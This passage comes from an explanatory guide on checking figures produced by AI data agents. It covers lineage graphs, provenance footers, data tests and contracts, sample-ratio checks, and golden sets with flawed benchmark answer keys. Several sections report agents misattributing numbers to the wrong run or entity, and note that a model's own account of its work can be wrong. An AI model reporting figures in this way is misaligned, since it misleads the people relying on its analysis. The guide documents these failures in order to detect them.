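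AI agents can do some of this tracing. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) planted faults in working pipelines and asked agents to find them. In one pipeline, a date error applied the previous day's exchange rates, so daily revenue, calculated three steps later, came out as $124 million instead of $127 million. Seven proprietary models identified the right cause 48% of the time on average. In about 18% of those correct diagnoses, the agent had inspected less than half of the objects on the accepted path from the fault to the symptom. It may have guessed, or it may have followed another valid path, since the grader accepted only one. A reviewer who gets a diagnosis from an agent should check which tables the agent opened.

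### Forward from a changed column

Once the reviewer has found the fault, the same graph shows what else it affected. The arrows lead from `refunds.status` to the refund totals and the amounts in the orders table, and then to revenue and revenue per customer. The agent's reply about the discount may need correcting, and so may any dashboard or report that uses those metrics. If the payment provider had announced the new wording in advance, the data team could have followed the same path before anything broke.

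Indirect inputs can make this list much longer. Zhang, Miao and Wang give the example of an online shop that wants to edit the column recording which web page a customer visited. One derived table copies the column, so the copy changes too. Another keeps only rows that match exactly in two places, so changing a page could remove a whole row, which affects every column in that table. When asked what the edit would affect, GPT-4o, an older model, found the copies but missed columns affected only through a join or a match.

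### Rows, cells and combinations

A column graph doesn't show which rows went into a result. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, a survey of research on the subject, describe more detailed records. Suppose a query joins the retailer's orders to its shipments and lists each customer with a shipped order once. Order A went out in shipments 1 and 2. For the customer who placed it, the database could record:

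- **The rows that contributed:** order A, shipment 1 and shipment 2.
- **The cell the value was copied from:** the `customer_id` in the row for order A.
- **How the rows were combined:** (A × 1) + (A × 2), where × means that the query joined two rows and + separates different ways of reaching the same result.

Order A appears only once in the list of contributing rows, but the formula shows that the query used it twice. If the query added up order amounts instead of listing customers, each of the two terms would contribute €100, the same double counting that turned €200 of revenue into €300.

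Recording all this for every row requires changing the database or rewriting its queries, which adds overhead. Column lineage adds less overhead and would still show that the €300 query has `shipments.order_id` as an indirect input. The company's definition of revenue doesn't involve shipments, so a reviewer who saw that dependency would have reason to check the join.

### Building the graph from code

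A company can build a lineage graph by parsing its code. A parser breaks a query into its parts without running it, and lineage software then traces each output column back to its source tables. This works without access to the data.

But SQL can leave out information the parser needs. `SELECT *` means "all columns", and a parser can't identify those columns without the table's structure. In Zhang, Miao and Wang's example, an existing tool, SQLLineage, added four wrong columns to one table and lost the links to another. Their own tool, LineageX, works out the definitions of the tables a query depends on before returning to that query.

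When the code is all SQL, parsers can be quite accurate, at least by their makers' measurements. DataHub, which makes data catalog software, reports 97–99% accuracy in its own benchmarks for a lineage parser it built on sqlglot, an open-source SQL parser.

Lineage is harder to extract from pipelines that mix languages. In *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked language models to extract lineage from 50 scripts in use at Microsoft, written in SQL, Python and C#. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 against lineage written by experts, and gave a zero if the set of source columns wasn't exactly right. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.418 with instructions alone and 0.767 when the prompt included one example with an expert's reasoning. Newer models would probably do better, but a missing link is hard to notice in a lineage graph that otherwise looks complete.

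Parsing also can't show whether the code ever ran. The version in the company's repository may differ from the one that produced last month's table.

### Recording what ran

Recording each run as it happens avoids that problem. OpenLineage defines a common format for these records, based on datasets, jobs and runs. A job is a recurring task, such as rebuilding the orders table, and a run is one execution of it. Each time a job runs, the software executing it sends a record of which datasets the job read and wrote, and when.

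Lineage records can be imprecise. In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues explain that OpenLineage has traditionally treated every input of a job as feeding every output. If one job uses table A to build table C and table B to build table D, the graph would also show incorrect arrows from A to D and from B to C. Column-level records can fix this, but many tools don't produce them.

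The format also couldn't describe a database view well, because a view is a stored query that behaves like a table but has no job of its own. Nor could it represent data passing from one job to another in memory, or the details of how a job transformed data from an outside service. Obuchowski and colleagues propose letting software record each connection explicitly, and OpenLineage's documentation now includes a format for doing so.

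Parsing covers code that hasn't run yet, and recording covers runs whose code can't be parsed. Neither traces a number that an employee copies into a spreadsheet by hand.

### Extending lineage to the agent's work

For an AI-made analysis, the graph has to continue past the company's tables to the AI agent's query, its result and the sentence in the reply. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard for describing where things came from, defines terms that cover these steps. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the orders table as it stood on a given day. An activity, such as a query, uses or produces entities. An agent, in this standard, is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, including a person or software. The AI agent that ran the retailer's query would count as an agent acting on behalf of the marketing manager.

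The standard also warns that an activity can use one thing and produce another that isn't derived from it. For example, an AI agent might query the refunds table and then calculate revenue from the full order amounts. The log would show that the agent had read the refunds, but a reviewer would have to look at the calculation to see whether it subtracted them.

A useful log contains the queries and code that the agent ran and the output of each, so a reviewer can find a number from the reply in an output and read the query that produced it. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI's data agent links each answer to the query results for this purpose. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes how Anthropic's agent labels every query with the conversation it belongs to and, where possible, the person who asked. Anthropic also logs which version of the agent's instructions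 was in use.

Software outside the language model should write the log, because a model's account of its own work can be wrong. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) tests this for database queries. A parser sits between the agent and the database and records every table and column in each query, so the agent can't leave any out. The test covered only nine exchanges, and views, stored procedures and renamed columns could still cause problems.

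### Right number, wrong source

Finding a number in the log shows that a computation produced it, or at least that the agent didn't invent it. It may still be the wrong number for the sentence. For example, the retailer's agent might report revenue of €48 per customer during the discount when the €48 in the log is the figure for the month before.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found many errors of this kind in research papers written by AI agents. They labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

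They built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the result files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered values and certifies the number only if the real value matches better than every altered one. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23% of the numbers it checked, and most of the others were traceable too, so a person should review numbers that fail this check rather than treat them as false. A language model given the same evidence recognized more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

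Financial analysis has the same problem. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about company filings, checking separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right thing. When asked how many Take-Two shares the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the number in a filing for one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. For the three agents tested, 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed any check matched their source but failed on meaning. These failures include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and some occurred because the search tool hadn't found the necessary documents.

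### The provenance footer

Few people who ask an agent a question will read its log. Anthropic's agent therefore adds a short footer to every answer, showing whether the number came from the semantic layer, a curated reference or a raw table, how recent the data is, and which team owns it. A reader who sees "raw table, freshness unknown" knows to verify the number before passing it on, and a company can use the source tier to decide which answers people should review.

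Anthropic says the footer doesn't make the answer more correct. The retailer's April revenue figure was missing refunds, but its footer would still have shown an official metric, current data and a named owner.

Peng and Zhao add that the footer now shows open data-quality warnings about the tables the agent used, such as a failed freshness test. The retailer's agent used `orders`, but the fault was in `refund_totals`, so a warning would help only if it were passed downstream along the lineage to `orders`. Anthropic already passes privacy labels from one column to the columns derived from it, and warnings could be passed the same way.

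### What the code and company documents add

Agents also use lineage to choose between tables before they answer. OpenAI's agent reads it to see how tables are related. When the semantic layer doesn't cover a question, Anthropic's agent uses lineage to find out which tables feed a concept and which are obsolete.

Xu and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to tell similar tables apart, because a table's meaning depends on the code that produces it. Two tables can have the same source and columns even though one includes only traffic from ChatGPT's own apps. OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, to read the pipeline code and describe what each table includes and excludes and what one row represents. For the retailer, the description could show that `refund_totals` includes only refunds marked "done". Someone who knew about the payment provider's new wording would recognize this as a fault.

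Some faults happen before the pipeline's code runs. When an OpenAI employee asked why usage of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December, the agent answered that much of the usage had gone unrecorded. A logging fault that began on November 13, 2025 had caused an undercount after the launch of ChatGPT 5.1. Xu and colleagues use the case to show why it helps to give the agent access to Slack messages and internal documents. Lineage would have traced the usage chart back to the table of logged events, and every step could have been correct, but it would not have revealed the events missing from that table.

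## Testing the data and reconciling totals

Lineage helps a reviewer who already suspects a number is wrong. To find faults that nobody suspects yet, companies test the data. A data test is a pass-or-fail rule that software checks, usually whenever new data arrives.

### Seven tests for the retailer

The retailer's data team could add tests in the order of this table. The rules near the top have definite answers and need only the data tables. For those further down, someone has to decide how much lateness or change to accept.

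| Test | Rule | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Each `order_id` appears once in `orders` | An import loads order A twice |
| Missing values | `customer_id` is never empty in `orders` | Some orders arrive without a customer |
| Permitted values | `refunds.status` is "done", "pending" or "rejected" | The payment provider starts writing "completed" |
| Matching keys | Every `order_id` in `refunds` exists in `shop_orders` | A refund has a mistyped order number, so the join drops it |
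| Freshness | The refunds file loaded within the last 24 hours | The provider's file doesn't arrive |
| Row count | `shop_orders` gains 850 to 1,150 rows a day | An import stops halfway |
| Distribution | The median order amount is within 20% of last month's | The website starts recording cents instead of euros |

Orders with no customer recorded would make the manager's figure for revenue per customer too high, and the error is easy to overlook. SQL skips empty values when it counts distinct customers, so these orders add to revenue but not to the number of customers.

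*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) expresses many such rules in one form. A column C passes a rule if a statistic M of the column lies within two limits, θₗ ≤ M(C) ≤ θᵤ. For uniqueness, M is the number of different values divided by the number of rows, and both limits are 1. For a shift in distribution, M is a distance between the new data and an earlier batch, such as the largest change in any value's share. If card payments fall from 60% to 55% of orders and no other payment type's share changes by more, the distance is 0.05.

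Researchers have reported data faults at large companies. At Google, a program that recorded the age of web documents switched from days to hours, so a 30-day-old document got an age of 720. Each value was still a plausible positive number, but a test of the distribution of ages would have failed immediately. At Amazon, the values in a language column changed from "en-gb" to "en-GB", which a check against a list of permitted values would catch.

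### Data contracts and blocked publication

A data contract records the rules for a dataset in a file that software can enforce. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, write theirs in a format called the Open Data Contract Standard. The main part of a contract for the retailer's refunds could look like this:

```yaml
schema:
  - name: refunds
    properties:
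      - name: refund_id
        logicalType: string
        required: true
        unique: true
      - name: status
        logicalType: string
        required: true
        quality:
          - type: sql
            description: Only known statuses
            query: >
              SELECT count(*) FROM {object}
              WHERE {property} NOT IN ('done', 'pending', 'rejected')
            mustBe: 0
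      - name: loaded_at
        logicalType: timestamp
        required: true
slaProperties:
  - property: latency
    value: 24
    unit: h
    element: refunds.loaded_at
```

The query counts rows whose status isn't in the allowed list. It would miss a null status, because SQL doesn't treat a null as being outside the list, so the contract also marks the column as required. The last lines set the freshness limit. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran advise measuring freshness from the last successful load, because a value can stay the same for weeks without being out of date.

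They argue that data that breaks its contract should never reach an agent. In their example, a company raises a price from $49.99 to $59.99, but the agent's data source hasn't refreshed. A salesperson might remember the change and check, but the agent quotes the old price, and the company loses $10 on every unit. A gate in front of the agent's tables would send the old record to a queue for human review, and the agent would reply that it has no current price.

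The failed test needs to stop the pipeline from publishing a new `orders` table. If the retailer held back only the refunds marked "completed", the table would still be missing them, and revenue would be just as overstated as before. Until someone fixes the fault, the agent can use the last good version and state its date.

### Comparing totals with an independent source

Reconciliation compares a total with the same total from an independent source. The retailer's payment provider might send a monthly statement of all the money it refunded. If April's statement shows €9,000 and `refund_totals` shows nothing, the mismatch reveals an error even if nobody foresaw that a status would be renamed. Reconciling revenue with the accounts would also expose the double counting that turned €200 into €300.

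Two correct totals can still differ slightly. For example, an order placed on March 31 may appear in the provider's April figures. The retailer therefore has to explain each difference or accept differences up to some limit, in which case the check will miss errors smaller than that limit.

The second source also has to be independent. Anthropic checks each business area's most important metrics daily against an approved dashboard, which can reveal that the agent has started using the wrong table. But if the dashboard reads the same tables as the agent, missing refunds would change both numbers equally, so they would still match. lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to faults in experiments, suggests comparing two data pipelines where a company has them, and looking at the records the pipelines couldn't merge.

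### Relations that must hold

Some relations must hold whatever the true answer is. Revenue by country must add up to total revenue. Shuffling the rows of the orders table must not change the total, and converting every amount to cents must make it 100 times larger. Software testers call checking relations like these metamorphic testing. It suits data analysis because the reviewer doesn't need to know April's revenue in advance.

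Each relation exposes particular mistakes. If some orders have no country, a query that joins orders to a list of countries will drop them, and the country totals will add up to less than the overall total. Shuffling the rows reveals queries that depend on row order, such as one that removes duplicates by keeping the first one. Tiny differences from rounding are harmless.

A reviewer also has to know which relations apply to which metric. The customer counts for March and April don't add up to the count for both months, because some people ordered in both. A wrong query can also satisfy every relation. The query that double-counts order A reports €200 for that order, €60 for B and €40 for C, which add up to its wrong total of €300.

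Software can also check an agent's intermediate results while the agent is working. Yan and colleagues built a system that does this, and it had 28.6% fewer silent errors than another agent, DS-STAR, across three benchmarks. They note that the available evidence limits such checks.

### The sample ratio test

In an experiment, the designers know in advance how large each group should be. Suppose the retailer runs the discount again, but this time software assigns 10,000 customers at random, with equal chances, to receive the code or not. The data then shows 5,150 customers with the code and 4,850 without. A chi-squared test measures how far the counts are from the expected 5,000 each:

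χ² = (5,150 − 5,000)² / 5,000 + (4,850 − 5,000)² / 5,000 = 4.5 + 4.5 = 9.0

If everything worked, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 370 experiments (p ≈ 0.003). This points to faulty assignment, or to a later fault that removed customers from one group. According to Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?*, the cause almost always arises after assignment, for example in logging or bot filtering.

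A few missing customers can distort a test's result, because they are often the ones the change affected most. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the news site MSN that increased the number of rotating cards on a page from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall because some people clicked so much on the new version that a filter wrongly classified them as bots and removed them. After the team fixed this, the test showed that engagement had risen.

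In another experiment, from lukasvermeer.nl, 2.48% of the 9,463 people recorded on the old version of a page and 2.51% of the 7,681 recorded on the new one did what the company wanted. The new version looked slightly better, but it took about five seconds longer to load, which disrupted the tracking. If the people missing from its count gave up and left, its true rate was about 2.04%, or 18% worse than the old version's. That is a worst-case assumption, but nothing in the data rules it out.

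These mismatches are common. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) reports them in about 6% of a year's experiments at Microsoft. LinkedIn reported about 10% among experiments that analyzed only users who met some condition. *Experimentation Platform at Zalando* (Huang, 2021) reports a rate of at least 20% at the online fashion retailer. Chance can't explain such rates, since even a fairly loose test would flag only 1% of sound experiments.

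Microsoft's list of causes includes assignment errors, pages that redirect only one group, incorrect joins in log processing, and biased conditions for choosing which users to analyze. The last could easily affect the retailer. If the agent analyzed only customers who had seen the box for entering the code, it would drop almost everyone in the group without the discount.

### Choosing a threshold

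Companies set different thresholds for this alert. The table shows how large the bigger of the retailer's two groups would have to be to trigger it at each threshold.

| Alarm if p is below | Used by | Bigger group, out of 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 sound experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | SRM Checker, a retired browser extension | 5,129 | 100 |
| 0.001 | Spotify | 5,165 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | Microsoft | 5,175 | 5 |

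The retailer's 5,150 would therefore set off only the first alarm. Microsoft can use a strict threshold because real mismatches on its platform usually produce p-values far below it. In an experiment with only 10,000 people, a real fault may not produce such a low p-value, so I would investigate a p-value of 0.003 even if it doesn't automatically block the result.

The number of experiments Spotify runs justifies its strict threshold better than the company's own reason does. Spotify runs more than 10,000 a year, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 500 false alarms a year, compared with about 10 at the stricter 0.001. Its stated reason is that a missed mismatch leads to decisions based on biased results, while a false alarm only wastes time, but that is an argument for a looser threshold.

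The same trade-off applies to ordinary data tests. Suppose the retailer gets 1,000 orders on an average day, with a standard deviation of 50, and a faulty import starts losing 8% of them. These are the chances of an alarm on any one day, if daily orders follow a normal distribution:

| Permitted orders per day | False alarm on a normal day | Alarm on a day with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | 4.6% | 34% |
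| 850 to 1,150 | 0.3% | 8% |

The wider range nearly eliminates false alarms, but the fault would probably go unnoticed for more than a week. Real sales also vary with weekdays and holidays, so a fixed range would do worse than this.

False alarms add up when a company has many tests. With 500 tests that each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the data team gets an average of 500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a day. If the tests are independent, only 0.7% of days will have none, so a company that blocked publication after any failure would hardly ever publish. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) warns of alert fatigue, in which people who get too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously.

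One way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm in each test. Tu and colleagues aim for a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01%, which for 500 daily tests means one false alarm every 20 days on average. Another way is to send a warning when a count looks unusual and block publication only when the data fail a definite rule, such as a uniqueness test, which doesn't fail by chance.

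Repeating a single test has a similar effect, because every look at an experiment's group sizes is another chance of a false alarm. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) corrects its daily checks for this. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses a statistical test that remains valid however often someone checks the data.

### Generating tests automatically

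Large companies have thousands of pipelines and tables with hundreds of columns, so people can't write every test by hand. Tu and colleagues' system learns tests from a pipeline's history. If a table has had exactly 50 rows in every past run, one for each US state, then a run with 10 rows is suspicious. The system searches for the combination of rules that catches the most simulated faults while keeping the estimated false-alarm rate within a set limit. On 2,000 columns from Microsoft's pipelines, it beat a wide range of existing methods. It was least effective at catching single wrong digits, which may barely change a column's statistics.

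Language models can write tests too. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), a small set of handwritten tests caught seven of 16 planted faults, but none of the six that involved the meaning of the data. After a language model added more tests, the set caught all 16. A larger handwritten set also caught all 16, but the model's advantage was that it took about 11 seconds.

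*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) measured how well LLM-generated rules work on new data. Between 87% and 100% of the rules ran without errors. The researchers then kept only rules with a precision of 1, which flagged no correct rows. On four of five unseen datasets, these rules found at least half of the rows with errors. In one case, allowing some false alarms raised the share of errors found by about 70 percentage points, to nearly 100%.

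A value can also be rare without being wrong. Simpler methods treat unfamiliar values as errors, so they flag uncommon first names such as Omayra as well as real errors. *Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) instead learns rules from large collections of tables, such as one that flags "Liechstein" in a column of mostly country names.

Whether an error matters depends on what the data is for. In PrismaDV, a system by Chen, Phani and Schelter, a language model reads the code that will use the data and writes tests for what that code assumes. The researchers damaged data in various ways and ran 60 programs on it. The damage broke the program or its assumptions in 673 cases and did no harm in 827. They compared PrismaDV with Deequ, an Amazon tool that suggests tests based only on the data. The percentages below come from their counts, because their precision and recall figures measure how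 well each tool recognizes harmless cases.

| System | Harmful cases rejected | Harmless cases rejected | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 83% | 84% | 45% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 55% | 14% | 77% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 33% | 66% |

Deequ rejected harmful and harmless cases at almost the same rate. It often detected real damage, but its alarms didn't indicate whether the damage mattered. PrismaDV's alarms were more informative, but with GPT-5 it missed 45% of the harmful cases. Newer models might miss fewer. Language models helped write the 60 programs, so the results may not apply to real company code.

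Tests learned from existing data can also miss a fault that the data already contains. PrismaDV discards any rule that its sample data violates. If the retailer had generated its tests in April, the system could have discarded a correct rule about refund statuses because the refunds were already marked "completed". Zero refunds would also pass a test based on April's totals. Someone who knows the business should review the generated rules, including the discarded ones.

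### Faults that satisfy every rule

Data that passes its tests meets the rules that someone wrote. Six of the retailer's seven tests would have passed while the refunds were missing. Order numbers were unique, every order had a customer, every refund matched an order, the file arrived on time, and the number of orders and their median amount looked normal. Only the seventh test, which checked statuses against a permitted list, would have caught the fault. Without that test, the retailer would have had to reconcile totals to find it.

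Tests also can't check events that nobody recorded. A row-count test may detect a sudden stop in recording, but growth can hide the drop, as might have happened when OpenAI's logging fault coincided with a product launch. If the retailer's website had never recorded orders paid by gift card, there would be no drop to detect.

A biased sample can pass every test as well. A fault that removed 200 keen shoppers from one group and 200 occasional shoppers from the other would leave the group sizes equal. Comparing the groups' behavior before the experiment could reveal this, and *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* makes this comparison for eight metrics over the preceding week. But the comparison covers only people in the data. Zalando tracks only visitors who consent, and Huang describes the resulting bias as a problem the company is still researching. Zalando's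 experiment data has no rows for visitors who declined, so no test of that data can show whether a discount would affect them differently.

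## Testing the AI against questions with known answers

An agent can misread data that has no faults. A company can estimate how often this happens by testing the agent on a golden set, a fixed list of questions that people have already answered, each with an approved answer or query. This tests the agent rather than any single number it produces, so a good score gives a reviewer some reason to trust the agent's next answer to a similar question.

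### Building a golden set

The retailer's data team would start by choosing questions. At OpenAI, Xu and colleagues choose questions that each cover a metric or type of analysis the company especially wants to get right. Anthropic has Claude draft questions from existing dashboards, which cover what employees ask most often, and people check the drafts. Claude also uses roadmaps and table descriptions to write plausible questions about the rest of each business area.

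Someone who knows the data then writes a query for each question. An entry in the retailer's set could look like this:

```yaml
question: What was revenue per customer in April 2026?
data_as_of: 2026-06-01
approved_query: >
  SELECT SUM(amount_after_refunds) / COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
  FROM orders
  WHERE ordered_at >= '2026-04-01' AND ordered_at < '2026-05-01'
```

The date matters because April's revenue keeps changing as customers return goods. If the team stored the answer in June and a refund arrived in July, the agent would fail the test in August for correctly subtracting the refund. Anthropic ties each question to a snapshot of the data from a fixed date, or grades the agent's query instead of its number. OpenAI's system runs both the approved query and the agent's query, then compares the results, which also works if both queries run on the same data.

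The comparison has to allow for harmless differences, such as an extra column. OpenAI's system passes both queries and both results to a grader, which returns a score and an explanation. A stricter comparison can reject a correct query. *SQLoom* (2026) reports that this was the most common problem, with 163 cases, in a review of suspicious examples from the training data of Spider, an older text-to-SQL test. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends storing several acceptable queries for each question and having a person look at any query that runs but fails the comparison.

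The team should rerun the questions after every change to the agent's instructions, its model or the tables it uses. Anthropic does this automatically and saves each result with the version of the instructions and the model, so the team can see which change broke an answer. Even changes that look sensible can lower the score. Anthropic once expanded its agent's documentation in three consecutive rounds, and the score fell each time. OpenAI runs its questions continuously because accuracy can fall even when nobody edits the agent.

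Anthropic initially required a score of about 90% in a business area before that area's owner could announce the agent to colleagues. After launch, an agent searches employees' conversations every few hours for corrections, such as "that's the wrong table", and these become candidates for new test questions. This keeps the test questions close to what people really ask, but it misses errors that nobody noticed.

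### What 40 correct answers show

Suppose the retailer's agent answers all 40 questions in its golden set correctly. If its true error rate is p, and each question is an independent draw from the questions people ask, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

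The agent could therefore still get about one answer in 14 wrong. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Correct answers | The true error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 out of 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 out of 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 out of 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 out of 299 | 1.0% |
| 36 out of 40 | 21.4% |

The last row shows a score of 90%, which would meet Anthropic's launch threshold. An agent with a true accuracy of only 80% would get at least 36 out of 40 about 8% of the time, so a company that applied the threshold to many business areas could easily launch a weak agent.

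Anthropic finds little benefit in writing more than a few dozen questions per topic, and says the useful number falls with each new generation of models. A few dozen is a reasonable number for finding gaps in what the agent knows, but too few to establish a low error rate. Anthropic says an agent should score close to 100% on its golden set, but treats such a score only as a sign that there are no obvious gaps.

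The calculation also assumes that the 40 questions are a random sample, which a golden set rarely is. If all of the retailer's questions concern revenue and orders, a perfect score doesn't measure the agent's accuracy on deliveries. And if the team keeps editing the agent's instructions until it passes, the score partly reflects fixes for those particular questions. To limit this, the team can set aside some questions that it never uses to improve the agent. Anthropic also tracks how well the golden-set score predicts accuracy on live questions, which is the most direct way to check the set's quality.

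### Errors in the answer key

If four of the retailer's 40 approved answers are wrong, an agent that makes no mistakes will score 90%, and one that makes the same four mistakes as the data team will score 100%.

Public benchmarks suggest that a test set may well contain errors. The January 2026 audit by Jin and colleagues found them in more than half of the examples it covered, 263 in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 in Spider 2.0-Snow. The auditors sorted the errors into four types, and some examples had more than one.

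| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 | The question asks for values strictly between two limits, and the query includes the limits |
| The query misreads the data | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, and the query doesn't add them up |
| The annotator gets a fact about the subject wrong | 28 | 9 | The query calculates a patient's age by subtracting one year from another, ignoring birthdays |
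| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

One question in BIRD's larger development set asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text and the official query sorts them that way, so it would rank an 11-minute lap as faster than a two-minute lap because "1" comes before "2". The question also doesn't specify a year, or whether the answer should be the driver's name or ID number. The auditors rewrote the question and the query, and added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap because nothing in the original data exposed the sorting mistake.

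Such errors also distort rankings. In the auditors' random sample of 100 examples, 48 needed correcting, and the corrections moved agents by an average of five places. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th, GSR fell from 4th to 13th, and Contextual-SQL fell from 1st to 7th. SFT CodeS-15B had earned credit on two questions by counting duplicates, the same mistake the official queries made. With only 100 questions, small gaps between agents are partly luck, so the corrected ranking isn't definitive either. But the corrections alone caused the changes, because the agents answered the same sample both times.

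An AI reviewer running on OpenAI's o3 did much of the searching. It writes a small query to test one part of the official query, looks at the result, and repeats this up to 30 times before writing a report. On BIRD Mini-Dev it flagged 274 examples, and SQL experts confirmed that 228 of them were faulty. That is 41.6% more than the 161 that experts from the Arcwise team found in an earlier audit. But the reviewer missed 23 of those 161, and 46 of its flags were false alarms, so a person still had to decide each case. The reviewer cost an average of $0.44 per example. At that price, the retailer could check all 40 of its questions for about $18.

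Later work supports the general finding, though not the exact rate. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random examples from BIRD's development set and found errors in 34%. Of those 68 errors, 47 were still in the revised version that BIRD's team released in November 2025. Other audits of BIRD and Spider have reported rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define errors differently. Zhou and colleagues estimate a rate of 37% for the whole development set, and calculate that at this rate nobody can reliably tell the top-ranked system from the next 20.

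A company's own staff should make fewer of these mistakes, since the most common type comes from not knowing the data. They can still benefit from the checklist in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* by Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), from the same university group as the January audit. SQL experts used it to review some 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and corrected errors in 61% of them. Several of its questions would suit any golden set:

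- Does the question have only one reasonable interpretation?
- Does the query return any rows?
- Does every filter in the question change the result?
- Does the query handle ties, duplicates and missing values correctly?

The retailer's golden set could also contain a wrong answer. If the data team had stored the answer to the April question while refunds were missing from `orders`, that answer would have been wrong even though the approved query was correct. An agent that wrote the same query would have passed. A golden set tests how the agent uses the tables, but not whether the data in them is correct.

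### When two queries return the same result

Suppose the agent calculates revenue per customer with `COUNT(customer_id)` instead of `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`, so it divides by the number of orders. If the test data contains three orders totalling €200 from three different customers, the agent's query and the approved query both return €66.67, and the agent passes. If the test data instead contains two orders from one customer, for €60 and €40, the approved query returns €100 and the agent's returns €50.

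This is why matching results on one database doesn't prove that two queries are equivalent. A formal equivalence checker looks for a database on which they differ. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, built one for grading text-to-SQL systems. It works in four steps:

1. It sets up small tables whose values are all unknowns.
2. It translates each query into logical formulas that describe its output for any values.
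3. A solver searches for values that obey the formulas and make the two outputs different.
4. If the solver finds some, the checker runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference, because the translation can be imprecise.

For example, if one query keeps rows with an ID above 1 and another keeps rows with an ID above 2, a table with just one row, with ID 2, is enough to make their results differ.

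If the search finds no difference, the queries are known to be equivalent only for tables up to the size the checker tried, which was five rows in these tests. No program can determine, for every pair of SQL queries, whether they give the same results on every possible database. In practice, small tables expose most differences. For the system with the highest official score, allowing more than three rows per table revealed few additional differences.

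The result also depends on the checker's assumptions about the data. *VeriEQL* (2024), the checker that Klopfenstein and colleagues extended, takes account of the database's rules, such as limits on the values a column can hold. If a rule limited each customer to one order, the retailer's two queries would be equivalent. A checker could therefore miss a real difference if it relied on a rule that the data didn't follow.

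Klopfenstein and colleagues applied their checker to ten systems' answers to the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. It lowered the systems' scores by 10 to 14 percentage points. The top system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, which moved it to fourth place.

The 57.8% figure is not that system's true accuracy, because some of the official queries are themselves wrong. In a sample of 50 of the system's queries that the checker had shown to differ from the official ones, the official query was wrong more than half the time. The system's query was wrong in 26% of cases, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. For example, one question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The official query should exclude patients with either of two normal results, written "-" and "+-", but a badly written condition makes it exclude only the first.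 It still returned the same birthday as the system's correct query, so the ordinary comparison did not detect the error.

A checker is therefore as useful for reviewing the answer key as for grading the agent. It produces a tiny database that a person can read, so the retailer's finance team would see one customer with two orders and could choose the count it wants. When the search finds a difference, it takes less than four seconds on average. The checker's main limitation is that it doesn't support all of SQL. It could handle at least 93% of the query pairs from BIRD, but only 51% to 61% of those from a set of harder Spider 2.0 questions.

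A company without such a tool can add awkward rows to its test data, as the auditors did with the 11-minute lap. The retailer's test data should include a customer with two orders, an order shipped in two parcels, a partial refund and an order with no customer recorded. In the audit, Jin and colleagues changed the data for six of their 100 examples, and this had little effect on the ranking of agents. Such changes could matter more to a company that wants to know whether one answer is right.

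False matches also affect how models learn. Zhu, Choi and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 32.8% when training rewarded a model only for returning the expected result. They corrected the training examples, added an equivalence check to the reward and also rewarded the model for using the background facts supplied with each question. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model trained this way, scored 93.8% on a corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev with one attempt per question, while people scored about 93% on a different part of BIRD. For questions like these, a model can now write queries about as well as people can, and low scores on the uncorrected benchmark are partly due to errors in the benchmark's answers.

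### Known answers for causal questions

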